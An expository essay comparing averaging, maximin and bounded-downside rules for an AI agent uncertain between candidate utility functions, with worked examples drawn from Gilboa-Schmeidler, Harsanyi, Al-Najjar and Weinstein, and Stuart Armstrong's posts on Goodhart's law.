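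*Certainty-independence* says that mixing two acts with the same sure thing never reverses the preference between them. Expected utility requires this for mixing with any act, and a person who values hedging will break that stronger rule. Offered black from B or a sure $35, she takes the $35, since 35 is more than 30. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether she gets her choice or a bet on red from B. Black mixed with red is worth 50, while the $35 mixed with red is worth only 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 30 = 32.5, so she now prefers black. The weaker axiom is easier to accept because mixing with a sure thing provides no hedge.

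A person who satisfies these axioms behaves as if she had a utility function u and a set D of probability distributions, and valued an act f at

V(f) = the smallest expected utility of f under any distribution in D.

The rule is ordinary expected utility when D contains a single distribution, and Wald's rule when D contains every distribution over the states. The theorem shows that a person can dislike uncertainty in a systematic way, but it doesn't prove that a rational person must dislike it, and it doesn't specify how large D should be.

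Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think the field has drawn the wrong conclusion from the urn experiment. In ordinary life, a person who offers you a bet often knows more than you do or can influence the odds, so avoiding bets with unknown odds is a sensible habit. On their view, subjects follow this habit in the laboratory even though nobody there is manipulating the urn. If they are right, the popularity of Ellsberg's choices is poor evidence that those choices are rational, but their explanation does not show that the choices are irrational.

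### From priors to utility functions

To apply the rule to uncertain values, we replace states of the world with candidate utility functions, and probabilities of states with credences in candidates. An option x is then worth

V(x) = the smallest value of p₁·u₁(x) + … + pₙ·uₙ(x) over all the credences in the set D.

When D allows any credences, the smallest weighted sum puts all the weight on the lowest-scoring candidate, so V(x) is the minimum m(x). When D has one member, V(x) is the Bayesian average. In the earlier example with options P, Q, R and S, the choice moves from one option to the next as D grows. In the first three rows below, the credences in A and B stay in the ratio of five to three.

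| Credence in candidate C | P | R | Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.2 | **8.2** | 6.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| From 0.2 to 0.3 | 4.7 | **5.5** | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| From 0.2 to 0.65 | −7.7 | 2.2 | **2.6** | 2.5 |
| Any credences in A, B and C | −20 | −1 | 2 | **2.5** |

Someone whose 0.2 could as easily have been 0.3 can therefore say so, and pick R without going all the way to S.

This approach gives up one premise of Harsanyi's theorem, that the overall ranking follows expected utility. It keeps the Pareto principle, because a gamble that does at least as well under every candidate also has at least as high a weighted sum for every set of credences. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's setting, a sure thing is an outcome that is the same in every state, and one utility function scores it. The counterpart here is an option like S, which scores 2.5 under every candidate. Those scores can be compared only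 if the candidates share a scale, an assumption that Gilboa and Schmeidler did not need.

Strong optimisation has a similar effect to an opponent, as Goodhart's law suggests, because it finds the options whose scores are mistakenly high. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation therefore need not count against caution here, even though an uncertain utility function is not an opponent. With three candidates at equal credences, an upward error of 300 in one of them adds 100 to an option's average. It leaves the minimum unchanged unless that candidate gave the lowest score, and even then it can raise the minimum only to the next-lowest score. If each candidate badly overrated one option in a hundred, independently of the others, all three would overrate only about one option in a million. Real candidates tend to share their mistakes, which weakens this protection, and a large downward error distorts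 the minimum more than the average.

### A guaranteed score

So far, at most one candidate was correct. The truth might instead be a compromise between them, with weights that nobody knows:

U*(x) = w₁·u₁(x) + … + wₙ·uₙ(x), where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

The minimum can never exceed this. By definition, each uᵢ(x) is at least m(x). Multiplying each of these inequalities by its weight and adding them up gives

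U*(x) ≥ w₁·m(x) + … + wₙ·m(x) = m(x).

A chooser who takes the option with the highest minimum therefore knows that its true score is at least that minimum, even without knowing the weights. No other single option guarantees a higher score, because the true utility function might give all the weight to the candidate that scores that option lowest.

Option S is worth 2.5 for any weights. If the true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 instead of the stated 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then P is worth 0.3 × 16 + 0.2 × 14 − 0.5 × 20 = −2.4. But if the stated weights are right, S is worth 5.7 points less than P.

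The proof applies to one option at a time, so the weights may differ between options. One candidate might be accurate about housing and another about food, and the minimum would still be a lower bound on the true score. This bound fails when the true score is below every candidate's score, which can happen if all the candidates omit the same thing.

### The least favourable credences

Randomising can raise the guaranteed expected score. Suppose there are two candidate utility functions and two options, one scoring (10, 0) and the other (0, 5), so each option has a minimum of 0. If the chooser takes the first option with probability q, her expected score is 10q under the first candidate and 5(1 − q) under the second. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, which happens at q = 1/3. Her expected score is then 10/3 under either candidate.

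An averager with credence p in the first candidate values the first option at 10p and the second at 5(1 − p).

| Credence in the first candidate | Average of (10, 0) | Average of (0, 5) | Best average | Average of the one-third mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.33 |
| 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | **3.33** | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 3.33 |

The best average is lowest at p = 1/3, where it is also 10/3. Statisticians call the credences at this point *least favourable*. The two values agree because of the *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. With finitely many options and candidates, the highest score one can guarantee by randomising equals the best average under the least favourable credences.

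Half of the theorem is easy to prove. A mix's guarantee can't exceed its average under any credences, and its average can't exceed the best average under those credences. So the highest guarantee is at most the lowest best average. The harder half is that the two are always equal. In the example, both are 10/3.

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to an agent that must learn how its environment works. It describes the problem as a game in which the agent picks a policy and nature picks a prior over a finite set of environments, without either seeing the other's choice. The paper assumes a known reward function and an unknown environment, but its proof relies only on the expected score being a sum over the agent's and nature's random choices, weighted by their probabilities. The sum keeps the same form if candidate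 reward functions replace the environments. In the paper's experiments, policies computed against an approximately worst-case prior were more robust than policies that assumed a uniform prior.

The theorem makes maximin seem more familiar to an averager, because maximin with randomisation amounts to averaging with pessimistic credences. The two still differ, because at p = 1/3 the averager is indifferent between the two options and every mix of them. These credences alone therefore give her no reason to randomise, and if she chooses one option she loses the guarantee.

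The least favourable credences also depend on the available options. If the second option improves from (0, 5) to (0, 20), the least favourable credence in the first candidate rises from one third to two thirds, even though nobody has learned anything about which candidate is correct. A Bayesian would say that these numbers describe the options and are not beliefs. A defender of the minimum can accept that, because the argument for the guarantee doesn't require them to be beliefs.

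The guarantee of 10/3 is also only an expected score. After the coin lands, the chooser has either (10, 0) or (0, 5), so the outcome scores 0 under one of the candidates. If the options are ways of spending a budget and the scores rise in proportion to the money, she can spend a third on the first option and two thirds on the second, and be certain of 10/3 under both candidates.

### The job in Chicago

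*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975), a review of Rawls's book, is the best-known attack on maximin. By Harsanyi's account, maximin and its relatives were the prevailing answer to decisions under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until people noticed what the rule recommends in ordinary life. He imagines someone in New York who must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires taking a plane, which might crash. The worst result of choosing Chicago is death, which is worse than a poor job, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however safe the plane and however good the job in Chicago.

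Suppose the New York job is worth 0, the Chicago job 1 and death −10,000. Maximizing expected utility means choosing Chicago whenever the chance of a crash is below about one in 10,000, but maximin requires choosing New York even if the chance is one in a billion. Maximin would also forbid crossing a street or driving over a bridge. Harsanyi attributes this to a failure of continuity, because a possible disaster determines the decision however improbable it is.

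This refutes maximin as a rule for everyday risks. It is a much weaker objection to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which treats known chances exactly as expected utility does. If the traveller knows only that the chance of a crash is between one in ten million and one in a million, she uses one in a million, calculates that the flight is worth about 0.99, and takes the job. Rawls could also reply that the example lacks the features he required, because airlines have accident records and the traveller cares a good deal about having more than the minimum.

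Harsanyi anticipated that reply. He concedes that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but argues that it does so only when it picks an option whose expected utility is at or near the maximum. When the two rules differ substantially, he finds expected utility reasonable every time. Ellsberg's original choice does not contradict him, because someone who gives black and red equal chances in urn B loses nothing by preferring urn A. But preferring urn A can reduce her expected winnings when the prizes differ. If the probability of winning on urn B could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, a cautious person prefers a bet on urn A that pays $61 to a bet on urn B that pays $100. Harsanyi would say she gives up $19.50 in expected winnings. She would answer that this figure assumes a probability of one half for urn B, which nothing she knows about the urn supports. They disagree about whether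 ignorance justifies treating the colours as equally likely, and the Chicago example can't settle that, since the traveller there has good reason to think a crash very improbable.

### The candidate that nothing satisfies

Harsanyi also objects to how maximin allocates resources. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover completely, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the doctor must treat the cancer patient because he is worse off, even though the drug would do far more good for the other.

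If we read the patients as candidate utility functions, the cancer patient is a candidate that scores every option low. Maximin's ranking then depends on that candidate's scores alone. It ranks an option scoring (5, 1.1) above one scoring (100, 1), losing 95 points under one candidate to gain 0.1 under the other. Rawls defended absolute priority for the worst-off person by appealing to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not merely as means. Harsanyi finds that reading of Kant forced even for patients. Rawls's argument, like Diamond's for a fair chance, doesn't carry over to rival hypotheses about values.

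In the extreme case, one absurd candidate can stop maximin from distinguishing between the options. If a candidate that scores every option at −1,000 is added to the table of P, Q, R and S, every minimum becomes −1,000 and maximin ranks all four equally. Averaging still ranks them as before, provided that A, B and C keep their relative credences, because the new candidate contributes the same amount to every option's average. Kleine Buening and colleagues encounter the same problem with unrestricted priors, where the worst case can be a world in which all rewards are zero.

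An alternative to maximising the minimum score is to minimise the largest *regret*, the gap between the best score available under a candidate and the score one actually gets. A candidate that scores every option alike produces no regret, so it doesn't affect the choice. But minimising regret can give different answers from maximin. Suppose two options score (10, 0) and (0, 5) under two candidates, and the chooser takes the first option with probability q. The regret is 10(1 − q) under the first candidate and 5q under the second. These are equal at q = 2/3, so the chooser takes the first option twice as often as the second, the reverse of the maximin mix. Minimising regret also doesn't remove the influence of an absurd candidate that has strong preferences among the options.

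Limiting the credences handles that case better. Suppose candidate C, with its −20 for option P, is barely credible, and D caps C's credence at one in a million. Including C on the list then lowers P's value by only about 0.000035. But someone has to choose the limit. Anyone who can say that a candidate deserves at most one part in a million knows something about its probability, and on Armstrong's view, that knowledge belongs in the average.

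### Predictable changes of mind

A more technical objection concerns agents that learn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. One bet pays 10 on black or yellow, and another pays 10 on red or yellow. If there are no yellow balls, the first bet wins with probability one third, so its lowest expected value is 10/3. The second always wins with probability two thirds, so it is worth 20/3. A person who ranks bets by their lowest expected value therefore prefers the bet on red or yellow.

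Now suppose she will learn whether the ball is yellow before she chooses. If it is yellow, she wins either way. If it isn't, she updates every prior in her set by Bayes' rule. The chance of black is now one third if there are 80 red balls, and 1 if there are none. Black therefore has a minimum expected value of 10/3, while red has a minimum of 0 because there may be no red balls, so she switches to black.

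She can foresee that, whenever her choice still matters, she will abandon the plan she now prefers, which she values at 20/3, and end up winning on black or yellow, which she now values at 10/3. So she would give up any amount less than 10/3 to avoid hearing the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein remark that a statistician who prefers not to look at the available data ought to be embarrassed.

The colours could also be three candidate utility functions. An AI system that takes the minimum might have a credence of one third in the first function and no idea how the rest divides between the other two. If its user offered to say whether the third function was correct, the system would rather not know. An averager with one set of credences and a fixed aim would never give anything up to avoid free information.

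Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a condition on the set of priors, which they call *rectangularity*, that prevents such reversals. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior made by combining one member's probabilities for what the news will be with another member's probabilities for everything else once the news is in. A person who updates each prior in such a set separately never has reason to abandon her plan.

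The urn fails this test. Under one prior there are no red balls, so the chance of "not yellow" is one third. Under another there are no yellow balls, so the chance of black given "not yellow" is also one third. Multiplying the two gives black a probability of one ninth, although everyone knows it is one third.

We could make the set rectangular by adding all the missing combinations. The probability of black would then range from one ninth to 1. The bet on red or yellow would be worth 0 and the bet on black or yellow 10/3, so she would choose black from the start and stick to it. To be consistent, though, she has to give up the one thing she knew about the urn, that a third of the balls are black. She can keep that fact if the news is whether the ball is black, because the original set is already rectangular for that question. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice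 shouldn't work for some questions and fail for others that are just as ordinary.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, defends the person who avoids the news. In his view, she avoids it because getting the news means losing the ability to commit to a plan, which she values, and not because she dislikes information itself. If she could bind herself to any plan in advance, information could never hurt her, since she could plan to ignore it.

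He supports this with a variation in which the news is useful. The bets are "black or yellow" and "red" alone, and the better one is worth 10/3 without news. With news and a binding plan, she could bet on red if the ball isn't yellow and on "black or yellow" if it is, which wins on red or yellow and guarantees 20/3. Without the binding plan, she will switch to black as before and get 10/3, the same as without news.

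Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected the comparison with a smoker who throws away his cigarettes, because a person can revise her model of an urn but a smoker cannot argue himself out of a craving. Siniscalchi answers that if she has thought it over and still has these preferences, calling them embarrassing only expresses a taste for consistency. That is a fair point about what one can demand of a person, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding which preferences to build into a machine.

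A designer has the advantage that she can often fix a system's whole policy before it starts, as Wald's statistician did. The shop that commits itself to testing one bulb limits its worst expected loss to 40. If it applies maximin again after the bulb lights up, accepting the crate could still cost 100 and returning it at most 50, so it returns the crate. It would do so whatever the bulb showed, because a shop that starts by allowing every credence from 0 to 1 still allows them all after any fallible test. If the shop's credences that the crate is good ranged only from 0.1 to 0.9, a working bulb would move that range to between 0.2 and 0.95. An agent that takes the minimum over all possible credences and reconsiders at each step can learn only from evidence that rules a candidate out completely.

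## Stuart Armstrong's argument for building caution into the average

Averaging looks most reckless when the candidate utility functions are linear, because gains elsewhere can then offset a disaster under one candidate. Stuart Armstrong proposes keeping the average but changing the functions. The 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* introduces him as a former senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who had moved to a company called Aligned AI. His fullest statement of the argument is *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, which sets up candidates that already treat some losses as catastrophic and then compares their average with their minimum.

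### Three kinds of variable

Suppose an AI system has a complete list of the features of the world that might matter, each expressed as a number. Armstrong sorts these variables into three classes. V1 variables may have roughly linear value, so two units are worth about twice as much as one. V2 variables may be necessary, as the existence of conscious minds probably is. V3 variables may be disastrous if they go negative, and his example is suffering. One variable can appear in two classes. For example, happiness might be in V1, and happiness minus some critical level might be in V3. To keep a variable v between a and b, one can put both v − a and b − v in V3.

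The V1 class has N₁ variables, of which only n₁ truly count, and likewise for V2 and V3. The system knows these numbers but not which variables count. A *selection* σ picks n₁, n₂ and n₃ variables from the three classes, and each possible selection gives one candidate utility function:

Uσ = (sum of the V1 variables in σ) × (product of H(v) over the V2 variables in σ) − (sum of e^(−v) over the V3 variables in σ)

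H(v) is 1 if v is positive and 0 otherwise, so if any selected V2 variable is zero or negative, the whole V1 part becomes zero. The V3 penalty is about 0.007 for a variable at 5, 1 at zero and 22,000 at −10. The post's formula takes the product over the selected V3 variables when it should use the selected V2 variables, an error that a reader pointed out in the comments.

If all selections are equally likely, the Bayesian average U is the sum of every Uσ divided by the number of selections. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n variables from N, and C(N − 1, n − 1) of them include any given variable. The second number divided by the first is n/N, so each variable counts in that share of the selections. This gives

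U = (n₁/N₁) × (sum of all V1 variables) × F − (n₃/N₃) × (sum of e^(−v) over all V3 variables)

where F is the share of selections that contain no failed V2 variable. With one failure, F is 1 − n₂/N₂. The post prints this factor as 1 − n₃/N₃ in one place, but its own derivation leads to n₂/N₂.

The minimum, which Armstrong calls μ, is the lowest Uσ. As long as the V1 variables are positive, the worst selection consists of the n₁ lowest V1 variables, a failed V2 variable if there is one, and the n₃ lowest V3 variables.

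| Change, with everything else in good order | Effect on U | Effect on μ |
|---|---|---|
| A V1 variable rises by 1 | Adds n₁/N₁ | Adds at most 1, and nothing unless the variable is among the n₁ lowest |
| One V2 variable fails | Multiplies the V1 part by 1 − n₂/N₂ | Cuts the V1 part to 0 |
| One V3 variable falls to −10 | Subtracts about 22,000 × n₃/N₃ | Subtracts about 22,000 |

If there are ten V1 variables, all at 10, and five of them count, U and μ both start at 50. If five of the ten rise to 100, U rises to 275 but μ stays at 50, because the five that count might be the other five. If those other five also fall from 10 to 9.9, μ falls to 49.5, so an agent maximising μ would reject the combined change. Armstrong objects that V1 variables are by definition the ones that trade off against each other. If low values of a variable are especially bad, it belongs in V2 or V3.

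The two rules are much closer on V3. With 100 such variables, of which five count, U includes only a twentieth of the penalty for any one of them. But the penalty grows so fast that moving the variable by only three units changes it by a factor of 20, so U penalises a fall to −10 about as much as μ penalises a fall to −7. U is more cautious than μ in one respect. Once five of the variables are at −10, a sixth can fall to −10 without changing μ, because the worst selection includes only five, while U drops by another 1,100.

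### A necessary variable that has already failed

The rules differ most over V2. Suppose there are 20 V2 variables, two of which count, and one of the 20 is already negative. There are 190 pairs, and 19 of them, or 10%, include the negative variable. The V1 part of U is therefore 50 × 0.9 = 45, while the V1 part of μ is 0.

Now someone offers the system a bargain. All ten V1 variables will fall from 10 to 0.01, in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of repairing the failed variable. Under μ, the V1 part is currently worth nothing, so an agent maximising μ accepts the bargain for its one-in-a-million chance of 0.05. Accepting cuts the V1 part of U from 45 to 0.045. An agent maximising U would give up at most a tenth of the V1 total for a certain repair, and about one part in nine million for a one-in-a-million chance of repair.

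Armstrong concludes that there is no limit to how much an agent maximising μ may throw away. The agent would also have no reason to protect the other 19 necessary variables, because their failure can't lower μ any further. In his own example, V2 has 10²⁴ variables, only one of which matters. A single failure then has a one in 10²⁴ chance of mattering, but the agent would act as if it were certain to matter.

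An absurd candidate exposes the same weakness in maximin, but this setting is more plausible. Not every worst-case rule has it, since an agent that minimises its largest regret would turn the bargain down. If the failed variable counts, refusing loses 0.00000005 in expectation, and if it doesn't, accepting loses 49.95. Armstrong also mentions replacing H with a gradual step that rises from 0 to 1 as v does, which lowers μ before a necessary variable fails. If one stood at 0.2 and the rest at 1 or more, the V1 part of μ would be 10 instead of the 50 that H gives. The change makes no difference once the variable is negative.

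U also has a weakness. With all 20 necessary variables intact, an agent maximising U will let one fail for any gain of more than 11 per cent in the V1 total. If each failure brought a gain of 15 per cent, the agent would let five fail in a row before stopping. This would double the V1 total and raise U from 50 to about 56, but there would be a 45 per cent chance that one of the five was truly necessary and that the V1 part was worth nothing. Someone who finds this appalling may be right. Armstrong would presumably reply that she does not really value the V1 total linearly at such stakes, and should change the function accordingly.

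The average tolerates errors in the numbers fairly well. If four V2 variables count instead of two, one failure leaves 40 instead of 45. Errors in the lists can be far more serious. If V2 omits a necessary variable, the system may sacrifice that variable for a trivial gain and lose everything. μ doesn't prevent this either, since no selection contains the missing variable.

### Treating an instruction as evidence

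An earlier example shows how a plain average can produce cautious behaviour without necessary or disastrous variables. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) describes a robot that loses 1 point for every turn before it reaches a flag. Its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, and the robot swerves around the baby and through some vases. They could add a penalty for vases, but then the robot would crush something else.

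In Armstrong's alternative, the robot treats the instruction about the baby as one example of what its designers care about. From other examples, it estimates that they value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby. The best route in his grid takes nine turns and crosses two unknown objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

In this example, the robot's caution depends on its estimate of how many objects the designers value. It loses 10/6 points in expectation for each unknown object it doesn't avoid, so a two-turn detour around one isn't worth making. The detour becomes worth making if the designers value more than one object in five. A robot that assumed the worst would treat every object as valuable and go up to ten turns out of its way to avoid each one.

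Designers may well get the estimate wrong. Armstrong imagines them starting at one in twelve, revising this to one in nine after some breakages, then to one in six, and stopping there, although in hindsight they value one in three objects. A robot that has noticed the pattern can go straight to one in three, and it then crosses only one object in his grid. Overconfidence can therefore be estimated too, just as one can estimate how late building projects usually run. Mistakes of a kind that nobody has yet thought of are harder to handle, and Armstrong admits that the model would need to allow for those as well.

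### A thousand variables and a fixed budget

Armstrong had already tried to show in 2018 that an average could be cautious about the whole of human value. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables that all start at zero. Spending x on a variable increases its value to √x. The agent knows that people care about five particular variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. Some of the 1,000 are "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same value.

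An agent that maximises only the five known variables spends 200 on each, which raises each to about 14, and leaves the rest at zero. Armstrong compares two better goals, the *mean* of the 105 variables people care about and the *lowest* of them. The agent can't observe either, but it can calculate the expected value of each for any spending plan and maximise that instead. Both expected values are Bayesian averages over the possible sets of the other 100 variables.

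We can add a plan that takes the minimum across the candidates, by maximising the mean that the agent would get if the 100 variables turned out to be the worst possible set. With 50 stiff variables, the plans look like this:

| What the agent maximises | Each known variable | Each ordinary unknown | Each stiff unknown | Expected mean of the 105 | Expected lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
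| The five known variables only | 14.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean | 8.30 | 0.83 | 0.02 | **1.15** | 0.02 |
| Mean under the worst set of 100 | 10.61 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 1.02 | 0.27 |
| Expected lowest | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | **0.58** |

The agent that maximises the expected mean nearly abandons the stiff variables, although it is almost certain that people care about some of them. Armstrong thinks this is a mistake if human value is fragile, so that losing one important thing ruins the rest. When each candidate includes fragility, as in the last row, averaging protects the stiff variables completely, about twice as well as taking the worst case over candidates that lack it. This is the best evidence for his view that caution should come from the utility functions and not from the rule that combines them. However, the protection halves the expected mean, so a designer who was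 wrong about fragility would lose a lot of value.

The post's graphs don't quite match its description, though the errors don't change its lesson. It reports an expected mean that falls from about 0.13 to 0.12 as the number of stiff variables rises from 1 to 99. The correct figures for a mean over 105 variables are 1.17 and 1.13. Dividing by all 1,005 variables gives 0.122 and 0.118, so the graph probably used the wrong divisor. For the lowest-value goal, the post describes an agent that neglects the stiff variables when there are few of them and treats all variables alike once there are about 40. At the stated cost, the best plan treats all variables alike from the first stiff variable, at a level that falls from 0.98 to 0.45 as more are added. A switch near 40 would fit a cost 1,600 times higher, which would result if the same investment produced a fortieth of the value.

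Wei Dai raised a more serious worry in a comment on the robot post: an AI system might go on for ever spending resources on things people might value but don't. In the budget model without stiff variables, the agent maximising the expected mean spends about 600 of its 1,000 on variables nobody cares about and achieves a mean of 1.17. It could achieve 3.09 if it knew which 100 mattered. Armstrong replied that some of this vagueness will never go away, and that a known loss may be worth accepting to avoid a likely disaster. That is reasonable if there is nothing more to learn, but otherwise the agent should find out what people value before it spends. Rohin Shah noted that Armstrong's later defence of averaging also leaves out learning.

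### When averaging is safe

That later defence, *When Goodharting is optimal*, lists four conditions under which Armstrong thinks we shouldn't unduly fear averaging. The agent must average over the candidate reward functions instead of acting on the most probable one. The candidates must include the ideal reward function, which must not lose credence for being complicated. The candidates' scales must be comparable, and the learning process must account for any diminishing returns.

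The condition about scales guards against something like the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Among many candidate functions, a few will be easy to satisfy, and an averaging agent puts its effort into those. Suppose there are 100 equally credible candidates and the agent can maximize only one. If 99 of them can reach a score of 10 and the last can reach 10,000, the agent maximizes the last, although that function has only a 1% chance of being the right one.

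Armstrong adds that failing some of the conditions matters less when a compromise can score fairly well under every candidate function. He adds another square to the robot's choice between the left and right squares. The new square earns 0.7 points a turn under the first function, which rewards going left, and 0.5 under the second. If the two functions are about equally probable, the average is about 0.6 on the new square and 0.5 on either of the old ones, so the robot chooses the new square. Once its credence in the first function passes 0.625, it goes left and stays there.

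The three-class model satisfies all four conditions by construction. It uses an average, its variables are complete, every selection is equally likely and has the same scale, and V2 and V3 contain the steep losses. Its results therefore show that averaging beats the minimum when a designer has already met these conditions, which is most of the difficult work.

### Can every reason for a minimum go into the average?

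Armstrong's main claim is more general than any of these models. Someone who prefers the minimum must have a reason, such as a theorem that limits how badly using the minimum can go wrong or a fear that averaging will cause some problem. He argues that we can then ask how bad the problem would be and how much we would give up to avoid it, and use the answers to improve the average.

In a weak sense this must be true. μ gives every outcome a score, so it is a utility function, and a designer can include it in the average. Suppose she gives it a weight of 0.1 and U a weight of 0.9. The agent then has some of μ's caution, and she can calculate what it gives up in return. In the example with 20 necessary variables, an agent maximising this mixture needs a gain of 23 per cent in the V1 total before it lets a variable fail, instead of 11 per cent. If one has already failed, it still rejects the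 one-in-a-million repair.

Armstrong also makes a stronger claim, which he describes as not fully proven, that an average can do at least as well as any other objective once it includes everything we know. Whether this holds depends on how one measures success. The average wins by definition if the measure is the expected score under the right credences, but it can at best match maximin if the measure is the score one can guarantee whatever the truth turns out to be. Armstrong also concedes that he compared a carefully built U with a μ that merely took the lowest of U's own components. Choosing the functions for a minimum with the same care might produce a much better μ, although he suspects that the result would look a lot like U.

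Some reasons for caution can be expressed as credences, as Armstrong's claim requires, including the general fear that maximising a proxy does harm. *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) considers an agent that maximises pieces of metal as a proxy for true nails. If the agent is unsure how the proxy differs from the goal, it might give equal credence to "true nails" and to the mirror image, "twice the pieces of metal minus true nails". The average of the two is exactly the number of pieces of metal, so the agent behaves as it did before. But people who worry about Goodhart's law find the mirror image implausible, so they give more credence to true nails. Suppose a default policy makes ten true nails and nothing else, while maximising the proxy makes 100 pieces of metal, only five of them true nails. The average favours the default once the credence in true nails exceeds about 97 per cent.

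Distrust of one's own numbers is harder to build into the average. Armstrong allows that people may be too clever when they try to account for all their preferences, in which case μ would be safer in practice. He would like the AI system to correct for this, as the robot did for its designers, but says we may be unable to program it to. Also, if a necessary variable has a 10 per cent chance of counting, U is the same whether that figure is well supported or a guess midway between 1 and 19 per cent. A designer who wants the difference to matter needs another rule, such as taking the lowest average over a range of credences, or has to change the utilities to imitate such a rule.

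Other reasons for using a minimum are not information. *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata* describes a person whose possible opinions on population ethics are fully known and split 45-15-40 between three views. No further fact would show which is her real opinion. The post accepts several ways of combining the views, including a weighted sum on a common scale and a smoothed version of the minimum, which gives extra weight to the view that fares worst. The weights are not probabilities that each view is correct, so there is no expected true score to maximise. Armstrong's claim is therefore strongest when a designer is unsure of a fact about her users, and weakest when the users' values are themselves unsettled.

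### Landmines

A reader's comment on the 2021 post describes a case where taking the minimum seems right because an opponent controls the facts and wants to hurt us. A vehicle must get from A to B, and every path crosses some places where the opponent could have laid a mine. The opponent has a limited number of mines, some of them duds, and wants the vehicle to hit a live one. The places that hold mines are like the V2 variables that actually count. The commenter argues that if we can't predict where the opponent will put the mines, we should find the worst distribution of mines and randomise our path accordingly, which looks a lot like maximising μ.

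Suppose one road crosses a single possible mine site and another crosses three, and an opponent has one mine that goes off 80 per cent of the time. An averager who treats the four sites as equally likely takes the first road and expects a 20 per cent chance of an explosion. If the opponent can predict this, he mines the first road and raises the chance to 80 per cent. If the averager tosses a coin to choose the road, the chance is 40 per cent wherever the mine is.

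The hard minimum doesn't find this answer if it only compares single roads, since the worst case on each is 80 per cent. The improvement comes from tossing a coin. Abram Demski had made a similar point in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), arguing that Goodhart problems caused by an opponent seem to require randomising. *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles* (2019) studies a similar problem on real maps, with driverless couriers choosing routes through the road networks of 12 cities while rivals try to disrupt them. In every city it found a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, and a few attackers were enough to disrupt a whole fleet.

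Armstrong can answer much of this objection. An averager who knows she has an opponent can predict how the opponent will respond to each of her policies and average accordingly. If she takes the first road with probability q, the opponent mines whichever road she is more likely to use, so the chance of an explosion is 0.8 times the larger of q and 1 − q. This is lowest when q is one half, so she maximises expected utility by tossing a coin. Her calculation still includes the worst case, as a prediction about the opponent.

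She can't fix her credences first and then average, because where the mine is depends on how she chooses. If she assumes the mine is equally likely to be on either road, as it would be under the opponent's best strategy by the minimax theorem, both roads look equally good and the average gives her no reason to toss the coin. The 2018 model has the same gap. When a commenter asked how it would deal with agents who notice where the money is going and divert some of it to themselves, Armstrong answered that it doesn't, "not really".

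Most uncertainty about values doesn't involve an adversary, since users don't change what they want in order to thwart the designer. The objection matters when people can see how a system weighs candidate utility functions and can influence the probabilities it assigns to them, for instance by misreporting their preferences to get a larger share of its effort.

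## Rules that average but limit the worst case

A *bounded-downside objective* averages over the candidate utility functions but limits low scores under any one of them. It suits someone who finds the average reckless and the minimum wasteful. The limit may be a floor that an option must reach under every candidate, a penalty that grows ever faster as the option's score under a candidate falls, or a cap on how much worse the outcome can be than a baseline people already know.

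### Floors

A floor rule picks the option with the highest average U(x) among those whose minimum m(x) is at least some level L. In the table of P, Q, R and S, a floor of −2 excludes P, which scores −20 under candidate C, so the rule picks R, which has the highest average of the rest. A floor of 0 also excludes R, which scores −1 under C, so the rule picks Q. A floor between 2 and 2.5 leaves only S, and no option meets a floor above 2.5.

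The guarantee is the same as maximin's, except that the chooser sets its level, L. If the truth is one of the candidates or any compromise between them, the true score is at least L. In return, the chooser gives up 1.8 points of average score with a floor of −2 and 4.9 points with a floor of 0. Moving from P to R raises the lowest score by 19 points and lowers the average by 1.8, which is less than a tenth of a point for each point gained. Moving from R to Q raises the lowest score by only 3 points and lowers the average by 3.1, and moving from Q to S raises the lowest score by half a point and lowers the average by 0.8. Most of the available protection therefore requires only a small loss of average score, which is why several quite different rules lead to R.

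If the options are ways of spending a budget, and scores rise in proportion to the money, a floor of 0 lowers the average score by less. The chooser can put two thirds of the money into R and one third into Q. This mixture scores exactly 0 under C and averages about 5.4, compared with 3.3 for Q alone.

A floor has the same weakness as maximin: any candidate utility function, however low its credence, can block an option. If one candidate scored every option at −1,000, no option would be acceptable.

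Minimising the largest regret avoids this last problem. Regret under a candidate is the gap between the best available score and the score one gets. In our table, the best available scores under A, B and C are 16, 14 and 2.5. R falls short of them by 7, 7 and 3.5, so its largest regret is 7, the lowest of the four.

However, the choice can depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose we add an option T that scores −10, −10 and 15. Its average is −5 and its largest regret is 26, but it raises the best available score under C from 2.5 to 15. R's largest regret is now 16 and Q's is 13, so the rule now picks Q instead of R. Adding T doesn't change the choice of an averager or of someone with a floor of −2.

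### The worst half of the credence

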